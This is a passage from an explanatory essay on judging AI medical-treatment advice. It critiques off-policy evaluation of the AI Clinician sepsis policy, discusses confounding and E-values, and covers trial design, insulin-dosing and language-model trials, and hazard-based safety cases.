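Suppose the outcome model predicts 34 percent for every patient, which is 6 points too low for severe cases and 24 points too high for mild ones. With the correct weights, the correction is half of +6 plus half of −24, or −9 points, which brings the estimate to 25 percent. If the weights are wrong but the outcome model correctly predicts 40 percent for severe cases and 10 percent for mild ones, its errors average zero in each group and the estimate is again 25 percent. The analyst therefore needs only one of the two models to be right. But both models need data on which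 patients were severe, and without it the doubly robust estimate is also 34 percent.

### Why a series of decisions uses up the data

Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care keep adjusting two treatments over several days: intravenous fluids, and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. To evaluate a policy for the whole series, the analyst multiplies a ratio for each decision:

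w = ∏ₜ [πₙ(aₜ | sₜ) / πₒ(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the patient's condition at step t, aₜ is the treatment the doctor gave, and πₙ and πₒ are the probabilities of giving it under the new and old policies. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With one decision and a policy of treating everyone, it gives the weights of 1.25 and 5 above.

If the new policy selects a single action in each situation, one disagreement with the doctor makes the product zero and removes the patient from the estimate. If a stay involves 13 decisions and each has an independent 80 percent chance of matching the policy, about 5 percent of patients remain. If the chance is 50 percent, about one patient in 8,000 remains.

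Gottesman and colleagues measured this loss in test data from 3,855 patients. An average of 25 patients had a weight above zero under the policy their algorithm had learned. These patients were also unusual, since they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

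The resulting estimates were so unstable that some lay many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, but this introduces some bias. In the sepsis data, a policy of never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors ranked above all the others on one such estimate. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those who had needed neither fluids nor vasopressors.

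One can also build a simulator from the records and run the new policy on simulated patients. This keeps every patient in the data, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount for delay. Their simulator gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although they calculated that a value of 50 would already mean that nobody died. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of newer simulators, warns that such simulators can amplify bias in the data because the records reflect how doctors chose treatments.

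### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment advice from such records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for the sequence of actions with the highest long-term reward. Their data covered 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They took up to 72 hours of each record around the onset of sepsis, divided it into four-hour steps, and sorted the steps into 750 states according to 48 variables. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions.

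As in the simulator, survival counted as +100 and death as −100. The team estimated how often each action led from one state to another, excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, and calculated the best action in each state. They built 500 models from different groupings of the data, kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound under weighted importance sampling, and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States.

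In the second dataset, the AI policy had a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Clinicians following the policy would have given less fluid, and would have given vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. The paper concluded that the value of the AI's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians.

That result is hard to believe as a measure of lives saved. On a scale from −100 to +100, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 8 percent at most, while 16.4 percent of these patients died in hospital. The advice would have had to halve deaths from sepsis, and according to the paper, attempts to reduce them with new treatments had failed for a decade or more.

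The team knew that a strict policy would leave few matching patients, so for the evaluation they assumed that the AI would take its recommended action 99 percent of the time and another action 1 percent of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation but gives very little weight to those whose treatment differed from the recommendation. With the 1 percent spread evenly over the other 24 actions, each difference makes the numerator of the ratio about 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

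Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in one of the original paper's graphs, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians' treatment. They argued that the evaluation gave almost no weight to difficult cases in which the AI's recommendation differed from the doctors' treatment. The four-hour steps could also hide the order of events. If a patient's blood pressure collapsed and then recovered after a vasopressor within one step, the summary might show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and the algorithm could learn to give the drug to people who did not need it.

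Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They explained that the zero-drug estimate counts only patients healthy enough to go without drugs. The AI policy could not have gained in the same way, because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. This answers the charge that the AI had merely learned to do nothing. But in giving this explanation, they also concede that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care because of which patients remain in the estimate. The AI policy was matched with different patients, but they may also be unrepresentative.

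The reply also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended action. That might be enough for a rough estimate if there were only one decision. But if 5 percent of patients match the recommendation at each of two decisions, only one in 400 matches both, and stays in the training data averaged about 14 steps.

The critique by Jeter and colleagues also had weaknesses. They tried to recreate the system before its code was public, using their own model, one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Their example of a patient left untreated for hours with low blood pressure came from this recreation, so it is weak evidence about the original. Komorowski and colleagues were right to object to that, but the objection does not make their estimate of the benefit more reliable. They granted that off-policy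 evaluation is "a very difficult problem" and called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device that directly recommends doses. Other researchers later built a safety case around it, but an argument that the advice is acceptably safe does not establish that it saves lives.

### Later policies, and the same problem

Researchers can run a policy in a simulation and see what happens, which they cannot do with hospital records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a 2019 experiment in which Oberst and Sontag simulated sepsis patients but hid their glucose levels and whether they had diabetes from the learning algorithm. Off-policy estimates for the learned policy were optimistic, but the policy performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

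Newer algorithms have not removed the shortage of matching patients. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* evaluated advice on a sedative used in intensive care. Under weighted importance sampling, the effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. The AI policy scored −0.475 and the clinicians 0.283, but the AI's confidence interval, from −3.197 to 1.222, was too wide to show which was better. Fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates future rewards with a model instead of weights, reversed the ranking, with 0.390 for the AI and −0.051 for the clinicians. The AI's interval was much narrower, from 0.361 to 0.420, but it does not account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

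*Smart Imitator* compares seven AI policies for sepsis with clinicians. The policies had effective sample sizes between 80 and 1,266, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians. All seven had a lower estimated mortality than the clinicians' 21.4 percent. But four scored worse than the clinicians on importance sampling, so the two measures conflict on whether those four are an improvement.

A policy may also have too little information in a new setting. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes a study of whether the AI Clinician could move from intensive care to emergency departments. In that study, fewer than 1 percent of patients had complete data by hour 6, and 49 percent received no treatment.

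In August 2026, Ren and Liao's *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* described how a hidden reason for a treatment decision can mislead an algorithm. Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because a patient is dying and care has shifted to comfort. The records show the dose falling as the patient gets worse, but they do not label the change in goals. An algorithm that imitates this pattern may recommend less support for a patient doctors are still trying to save.

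Ren and Liao compared two policies. The one that imitated doctors more closely also had a slightly higher off-policy value, 65.3 against 63.4. Ren and Liao then raised the recorded level of lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen, while holding each patient's other measurements fixed. The higher-scoring policy reduced overall treatment by about 15 percent at moderate to high lactate levels, while the other increased it by about 10 percent over the full range.

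Their test is limited because it checks whether advice follows a guideline, not whether patients survive. Changing lactate alone may also create combinations of measurements that rarely occur in real patients. The policy that did better on the test was their own design, and without labels for comfort care, they could not confirm that comfort care caused the pattern. Still, the test exposed worrying advice that the usual scores had missed. Komorowski and colleagues had recognized the danger in 2018 and tried to exclude patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment. They identified these patients indirectly, by looking for those whose vasopressors stopped at the end of the data and who died within 24 hours.

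### Patients whose care happened to match

A simpler analysis compares patients whose treatment agreed with the advice with patients whose treatment did not. If the first group did better, the advice looks good. In the infection example, this comparison gets the best and worst policies the wrong way round:

| Policy | Mortality where care agreed | Mortality where care disagreed | Mortality if everyone followed it |
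|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 34% | 24% | 25% |
| Treat severe cases only | 27.5% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Treat no one | 24% | 34% | 37.5% |

The patients whose care matched "treat no one" were the untreated ones, and most of them had mild infections. The figure for the middle policy is right only because doctors' decisions happened to match it equally often in severe and mild cases.

The AI Clinician paper used this kind of evidence too, reporting that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations and rose as the doses diverged. Months before its publication, Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, had shown how such a curve can arise. They plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves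 were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a large gap is often just a sign that the patient was very sick. The 2019 reply acknowledged another flaw in the original graph, which averaged the gaps over each stay, so a patient given a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

Researchers still use the method. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma*, developed a model to decide which lymphoma patients should continue on the drug rituximab after initial treatment. In a test group of 77 patients, the disease progressed within two years in 14.8 percent of those whose care matched the model's recommendation and in 38.0 percent of the others.

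The model's ability to choose between patients explains little of that gap. The model recommended the drug for 62 of the 77 patients, so agreeing with it mostly meant getting the drug. The gap is almost the same if we ignore the recommendations, with the disease progressing in 4 of 26 treated patients (15.4 percent) and 19 of 51 untreated ones (37.3 percent). The disease did not progress in any of the 15 patients for whom the model advised against the drug, whether or not they took it. The model may have identified people at low risk, but 15 patients are too few to show that the drug would not help such people.

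The paper also classifies individual outcomes as supporting or undermining the advice, but no outcome could count against a recommendation to treat. If the model recommended the drug and the disease progressed without it, the recommendation counts as reasonable, and it still does if the disease progressed despite the drug, on the grounds that the patient was evidently at high risk.

The researchers call the comparison "hypothesis generating" and warn that unrecorded clinical factors may explain its result. They also set time zero at the decision about maintenance treatment, adjusted for recorded differences and checked overlap. Their adjusted estimate of the drug's average effect was about 9 percentage points, far smaller than the 23-point gap between patients whose care agreed with the model and those whose care did not.

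### What sensitivity analysis can repair

Analysts can reduce some problems that show up in the data, for example by capping extreme weights. In the infection example, limiting the weight of each treated mild patient to 2.5 would raise the effective sample size from 320 to 450. But it would also move the weighted estimate from 25 to 30 percent, reversing the comparison with the 29 percent under past practice. Reporting the result under several caps shows how far the conclusion depends on a few patients.

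Analysts can also restrict the comparison to patients for whom both options were realistic. When Gao, Liu and colleagues did this, about 70 percent of their cohort remained and the average effect fell from 9 to 7 points. That is reassuring about the patients who remained, but it is not evidence about the rest, for whom the tool can still issue recommendations.

Unrecorded confounding is harder to deal with. The E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

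E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the analysis of the infection records leaves out severity, the drug appears to multiply the risk of death by 34/24, or 1.42, which gives an E-value of about 2.2. To account for all the apparent harm, a hidden factor would therefore have to be associated with both treatment and death by a risk ratio of at least about 2.2 each. Severity is well above that threshold and strong enough to reverse the result, since severe cases were four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and four times as likely to die.

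For the quarter of lymphoma patients with the largest predicted benefit, Gao, Liu and colleagues report a conservative E-value of 2.23 and conclude that causal credibility is high. Their model had already adjusted for disease stage, blood counts and other known risks, so a hidden factor would need that strength even after accounting for them. But the infection example, with nearly the same E-value, shows that an ordinary clinical fact can be strong enough. Whether such a factor exists depends on how doctors made their decisions, which the E-value does not measure. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for sepsis care, calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "rarely true".

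Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians whether the records contain the information that guides their decisions. A hospital that plans to evaluate advice from past records could start by recording why doctors chose or withheld a treatment, including when the goal of care changed to comfort. It may be impossible to recover those reasons for patients already treated, and only randomizing future patients would remove the need to know them.

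## Testing advice in trials

A randomized trial assigns the advice by chance, which removes the confounding that no analysis of past records can rule out. Many studies compare an algorithm with doctors, but most medical advice goes to someone who can ignore it. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* that trials should compare decision-makers who have the tool with those who don't.

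### Running a system silently

Hospitals often start with a cheaper test called a silent trial, in which the system processes data from live patients but staff can't see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial. Its developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two silent datasets. Silent trials also expose practical faults. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* mentions inputs that fail to arrive, slow responses and more alerts than staff can handle.

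Hiding a prediction from the people who would act on it makes for a cleaner test. Unlike the radiotherapy model's predictions, a hidden prediction cannot change the outcome that evaluators score it against.

A trial of advice needs to test what happens when people act on it. Suppose a hospital silently runs a system that recommends the drug for every patient in the infection example, without showing doctors the recommendations. Among 1,000 patients, the system disagrees with the doctors about the 500 they leave untreated, and 120 of those 500 die. If the doctors had followed the advice, 80 of them would have died. The hospital can count the 120 deaths, but it cannot observe how many patients would have died with treatment, however long the silent trial runs.

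A silent run is still worth doing because it shows how often the advice would change a decision and lets clinicians check the recommendations for dangerous ones. *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials and off-policy evaluation to get the most from cheap evidence before paying for a randomized trial.

### Patients, clinicians or wards

The simplest design randomizes patients, so that a doctor sees the system's advice for some and not for others. But a doctor who sees the system recommend a drug may later prescribe it unprompted to a patient in the control group. This contamination makes the two arms more alike. Such a trial estimates the effect of showing advice about one more patient to a doctor who has already learned from the system, which may be much smaller than the effect of introducing the system.

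Randomizing clinicians keeps most of that learning in one arm, though colleagues still talk and share patients. Randomizing whole wards or hospitals reduces contamination further and captures the effect on a team. However, patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

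Here m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients on the same ward. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

A hospital that intends to install the system everywhere can use a stepped-wedge design, in which all wards start without the advice and adopt it in a random order. Most patients treated with the advice are therefore treated later than those treated without it, so analysts have to separate its effect from other changes over time. Staff who rotate between wards may also bring new habits to wards that don't have the advice yet. A before-and-after comparison is even weaker, because if mortality was already falling from 29 to 27 percent, a system with no effect would appear to save lives.

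### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose the hospital now wants to test the advice properly. If doctors always followed it, mortality would fall from 29 to 25 percent, according to the estimate that took severity into account. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The number of patients they need in each arm is

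n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.29 and p₂ = 0.25, this gives about 1,930. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the arms, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the size of the trial. The gap commonly narrows when doctors reject some of the advice that differs from their own plan, or when doctors in the control arm pick up some of it.

| What doctors do | Mortality without and with advice | Patients per arm |
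|---|---|---|
| Follow all the advice, with no contamination | 29% and 25% | 1,930 |
| Follow all of it, but control doctors make a quarter of the same changes | 28% and 25% | 3,390 |
| Follow half of the advice that differs from their plan | 29% and 27% | 7,900 |
| Follow half, and control doctors make a quarter of the changes | 28% and 27% | 31,300 |

These figures assume that researchers randomize individual patients, and a trial that randomizes wards would need more patients. Trials of this size are possible. *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification* used data on 14,949 patients from GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a cluster-randomized trial of decision support for stroke.

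Doctors already give the drug to half of the patients, so much of the trial's expense goes on patients for whom the advice changes nothing. Researchers could instead have doctors enter a plan first, then randomize only the patients for whom the system's advice differs from that plan. In the infection example, 24 percent of those patients would die without the drug and 16 percent with it. The trial would then need about 390 patients per arm if doctors followed all of the advice, or 1,680 if they followed half. The hospital would have to screen twice as many patients as it randomized, but the total would still be far smaller than if it randomized every patient. However, doctors would have to commit to a plan before seeing the advice, which may not be how they would use the system after the trial. Randomizing patient by patient also brings back the problem that doctors learn from the advice.

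### Insulin advice and the doctors it was compared with

Insulin dosing has the most randomized trials of AI advice, partly because the outcome is quick to measure. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) identified seven such trials, one of which had six participants. They describe the evidence as limited by small samples and short follow-up.

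Several of these studies aimed to show that the advice is about as good as an expert's. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new option may be, then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything worse than that margin. *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) used this design. The trial randomized 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes to have their insulin pumps adjusted every three weeks, either by software or by physicians at specialist centres. After six months, the software group spent 50.2 percent of the time in the target glucose range and the physician group 51.6 percent, which met the test for non-inferiority. All three severe adverse events occurred in the physician group, but three events are too few to show that the software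 was safer. A charity funded the study through DreaMed Diabetes, the company that makes the software.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system's insulin dosing advice for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They randomized 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals and followed them for five days. Patients dosed on the system's advice spent 76.4 percent of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6 percent for those dosed by senior endocrinologists. The difference was 2.7 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The noninferiority margin was 6 points, equivalent to nearly an hour and a half more each day outside the target range. Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations.

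That adoption figure matters more here than it would in an ordinary trial, because doctors who ignore the advice make it easier to show that the system is non-inferior, but harder to show that it is better. For example, a system's doses might reduce patients' time in range by 8 points if doctors always followed them. If doctors follow half of them, the loss is 4 points and a large enough trial will show the system to be non-inferior. If doctors reject every dose, both groups get the same care and the system passes easily. Ying and colleagues can rule this out because their doctors accepted almost all of the system's advice.

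Their trial has other limits. The three senior physicians who set the comparison doses were also co-authors, though the outcome came from glucose sensors whose readings neither doctors nor patients used during the study. Specialists also reviewed every recommendation, but the system would be most useful on wards without an endocrinologist, where the person checking the dose would be less likely to notice a bad one.

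In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) evaluated RL-DITR, a system that learned insulin dosing by reinforcement learning. They first tested it as one would test a classifier, treating an expert panel's doses as the correct answers. Its doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. They then gave its advice to the doctors of 16 inpatients for five days. The doctors adopted 90.2 percent of the advice, and the patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. Because the trial had no comparison group, it can't show how much of this fall the advice caused.

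Nobody knows how much of that fall the system caused. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control and would presumably have improved under ordinary care. In the later trial by Ying and colleagues, run partly at the same Shanghai hospital, patients whose doctors worked unaided did nearly as well as the others. The RL-DITR researchers rightly call their study a proof of concept and ask for a larger randomized trial.

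A weaker comparator makes it easier to show a benefit. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* reports a 12-week trial in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes. Half received weekly dose advice and half used an ordinary calculator that does not adapt to the user. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over roughly three months, fell by 0.40 percentage points more with the advice (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.75). This shows the advice was better than the calculator, but not that it was as good as a specialist. Rodrigues and colleagues also cover another adaptive calculator, which did not improve control. People accepted 78.7 percent of its suggestions, compared with 93.5 percent for the standard calculator.

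### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, hosted a large trial of advice from a language model. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each officer's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 officers, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis.

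Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. Adjusting for the officer and the clinic reversed the direction of the result, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 in the AI's favour, with a 95 percent interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The reversal probably happened because patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. The researchers conclude that, per 1,000 patients, the advice might prevent as many as 13 failures or cause one extra failure, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

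The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its planners assumed that the advice would halve treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a large effect to expect from any advice. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent, with the same allowance for clustering, would require about 16,200 patients per arm. For deaths and hospital admissions, the researchers cite simulations suggesting that detecting a modest difference would require more than 100,000 patients.

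Officers also followed much of the advice only in part. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and rated about 92 percent of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5 percent, partly followed 57.3 percent and ignored the rest. Contamination may have narrowed the gap between the groups further, because officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. Penda had also used a nearly identical tool in an earlier project covering about 40,000 visits, so some control officers may have learned from it before the trial began.

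Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes, with an odds ratio of about 1.7 for each. But the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so better notes are weak evidence that patients received different care.

Trials on written cases don't measure whether advice improves patients' health, because no patient's health depends on the response. Gao and colleagues cite one such trial, in which 50 physicians made more accurate decisions about chest pain after reading GPT-4's recommendations. A written case can have a correct answer because its writer supplies one.

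### Borrowing evidence from guidelines

Many developers would say that trials of a system's advice are often unnecessary. If researchers have already shown that a drug works, the developer of a system that reminds doctors to give it does not have to show this again. The developer has to show that the software correctly applies the guideline recommending the drug and that doctors act on the reminders. Applying the guideline is a classification problem with known correct answers, because the guideline specifies the right advice.

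Measuring whether advice changes treatment, rather than whether it prevents deaths, can make a trial much smaller. Suppose earlier drug trials had established that the infection drug cuts deaths by a third in both severe and mild cases. If doctors followed half of the advice that differed from their plan, the share of patients receiving the drug would rise from 50 to 75 percent. A trial could detect that change with about 55 patients per arm, but would need 7,900 per arm to detect the resulting fall in deaths. Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2017) took this approach in *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, randomizing Dutch general practices and measuring whether doctors followed the national guideline for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes.

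The argument works well for the system that Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*. Patients with type 2 diabetes told a smart speaker their glucose reading each day, and it told them how much insulin to take. The AI handled only the conversation. The dosing rules came from two American endocrinology societies, and each patient's clinician chose and approved the protocol.

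Among 32 adults followed for eight weeks, those with the speaker took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while fewer than half of the control group reached it within the 56 days. Participants with the speaker took 83 percent of their insulin as instructed, compared with 50 percent in the control group, and had their dose adjusted an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6. The trial was small and everyone knew which group they were in, but it only had to show that people do better when a person or device applies the dosing rules every day, and it did. It did not have to show that the rules were sound, so a developer who replaced the fixed rules with a learned policy could not rely on this result.

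In other cases, no existing trial supports the advice. Doctors treating septic shock usually start with one vasopressor, norepinephrine, and may add a second, vasopressin. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* explains that guidelines are vague about when to add it because no randomized trial has identified the best strategy. The study, OVISS, applied reinforcement learning to the records of 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's summary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), reports that the model recommended starting vasopressin earlier and more often than doctors did, and that patients treated that way had lower mortality. This is an association in past records, so it does not establish that earlier vasopressin reduced mortality, as the CHEST Physician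 headline claims. A doctor might be able to defend giving any dose the model recommends, but no trial supports the claim that a particular patient should have it now.

The same gap appears whenever a guideline allows a range and the system picks a value within it. A trial showing that insulin helps people with diabetes does not show that 14 units will work better than 10 for a particular patient. Developers who advertise personalized treatment are claiming to improve on the average recommendation, so they cannot also rely on the trials that support that average recommendation.

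Advice can also match the guideline and be wrong for the patient, because it may give the wrong drug or dose or misread the patient's history. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. They judged that 99 percent of its management guidance agreed with local guidelines, but they also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the visits, or 7.8 percent, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes.

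Closer compliance with guidelines does not always improve patients' health. According to the research summarized in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, tools that advise on antibiotics tend to improve agreement with guidelines, but the evidence that patients benefit is mixed. Compliance is therefore good evidence of benefit when a system applies a fixed rule backed by strong trials to patients like those in the trials. The further a system departs from these conditions, the more it needs its own trial.

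### When the model changes before the trial ends

The Penda trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared eleven months later. Newer models had overtaken GPT-4o by then, so Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark". If every trial tests a system that nobody would install by the time the results appear, it is fair to ask why anyone should run one.

Some trial designs can reduce the time or the number of patients needed. In an adaptive trial, researchers plan in advance to check the results partway through, when they may stop early or drop a version that is doing badly. This saves time mostly when the effect is large. A platform trial keeps running under one protocol while new versions enter and old ones leave. Testing three versions of the infection advice would take 11,580 patients in separate trials but 7,720 with one shared control group.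 Because care changes over the years, the versions could share all of those controls only if they were tested at the same time. Each version would still need its own 1,930 patients.

The more promising reply is to make trials a normal part of care, so that each one costs less and starts sooner. At NYU Langone Health in New York, researchers randomized medical practices by changing a setting in the electronic record that showed or hid recommendations from a tool that compares drug costs. *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates* explains that the researchers could later extend the follow-up from July to December 2021 because the settings were still in place. The CASPER pilot plans a similar approach for septic shock. According to DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, it aims to enrol 300 patients and use software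 inside the record system to randomize them to early vasopressin or the usual timing.

Researchers can also test the treatment decision separately from the software. The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* page describes a trial in which groups of patients get vasopressin at either a lower or a higher threshold, with each site switching between the two. The result will still be useful after current models are obsolete. But it will not show whether an algorithm can choose when to start vasopressin for each patient better than a simple threshold, so it can support only part of what the OVISS model recommends.

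Silent running becomes useful again once one version has passed a trial. The developer can run the old and new versions side by side and count how often their advice differs. Suppose the old version reduced mortality by 4 percentage points and the new one changes the advice for 5 percent of patients. If doctors follow both versions equally, the update would have to raise mortality among those patients by 80 percentage points to cancel the benefit. If it changes the advice for 30 percent of patients, a rise of about 13 points would be enough, and the old trial no longer provides much reassurance.

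## Controlling hazardous advice and the person who receives it

A trial can show that a system's advice saves lives on average and still miss a rare fatal error. Suppose the infection system lowers mortality from 29 to 25 percent but also recommends a fatal overdose for one patient in 2,000. In a trial arm of 1,930 patients, that would cause about one death among more than 480 others, and the trial would still count as a success. Safety engineers therefore start by listing the actions that could seriously hurt someone, then work out what could lead a system to recommend them.

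### From average error to hazards

The insulin doses recommended by RL-DITR differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average. That average could mean that every dose was off by about a unit, or that 99 doses were off by 1 unit and one was off by 19, which might be enough to cause a fatal drop in blood sugar.

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as giving the maximum dose of a vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Having identified it, engineers rate the severity of the possible harm, here a stroke, bleeding or organ failure. Then they estimate its likelihood, which for advice is a product of four probabilities:

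P(harm) = P(patient is in that state) × P(dangerous advice, given the state) × P(someone follows it) × P(harm, if followed)

If the risk is too high, safety engineers write a safety requirement, for example that the software must never recommend the maximum dose above a certain blood pressure. They then gather evidence that the system meets it. Some risk always remains, and someone has to decide whether the benefits justify it. A safety case sets all this out as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

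The developer of a sepsis alarm might set an acceptable false-negative rate of 10 percent, count the missed cases afterwards and adjust the threshold. This treats all misses as equally bad and relies on someone being able to recognize them later. Dosing advice is harder to assess this way because the harm from an error depends on the patient. Five extra units of insulin may do little harm to a patient with very high blood glucose but be dangerous for one whose glucose is already low. The records also don't show which dose would have been best, but an engineer can check whether the software recommended a forbidden dose without knowing the best one.

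### The AI Clinician's safety case

Festor, Jia and colleagues applied this approach to the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022). They followed AMLAS, a method that links the hazards of a whole system to requirements for its machine-learning parts. Because experts disagree about the right doses, the team used clinical opinion and the literature to define four extreme cases of under- or overdosing. They then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in 984,269 data points from intensive care records.

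| Hazardous decision | Times patients were in this state | How often clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

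These doctors' apparent carelessness is probably at least partly due to definitions that count reasonable care as hazardous. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill, and may have judged that those patients could tolerate it. Some of the other untreated patients were dying, although the team had tried to exclude such patients. The thresholds are also debatable. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) explains that no single blood pressure target suits every patient with sepsis, and that doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

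The team then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they found by trial and error. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. On the same data, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 (6.6 percent fewer than the clinicians), and the retrained version recommended 18,929 (11.9 percent fewer than the clinicians).

That is a modest improvement for a system retrained specifically to avoid four things. A penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. On the original system's scale, where survival scores +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty offsets a 15-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival, so the algorithm will still choose a hazardous action if the records suggest it improves survival by more than that. The original system also gave the same advice to all patients it had sorted into the same state. If the new version does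 too, a dose that suits most patients in a state could be hazardous for a few.

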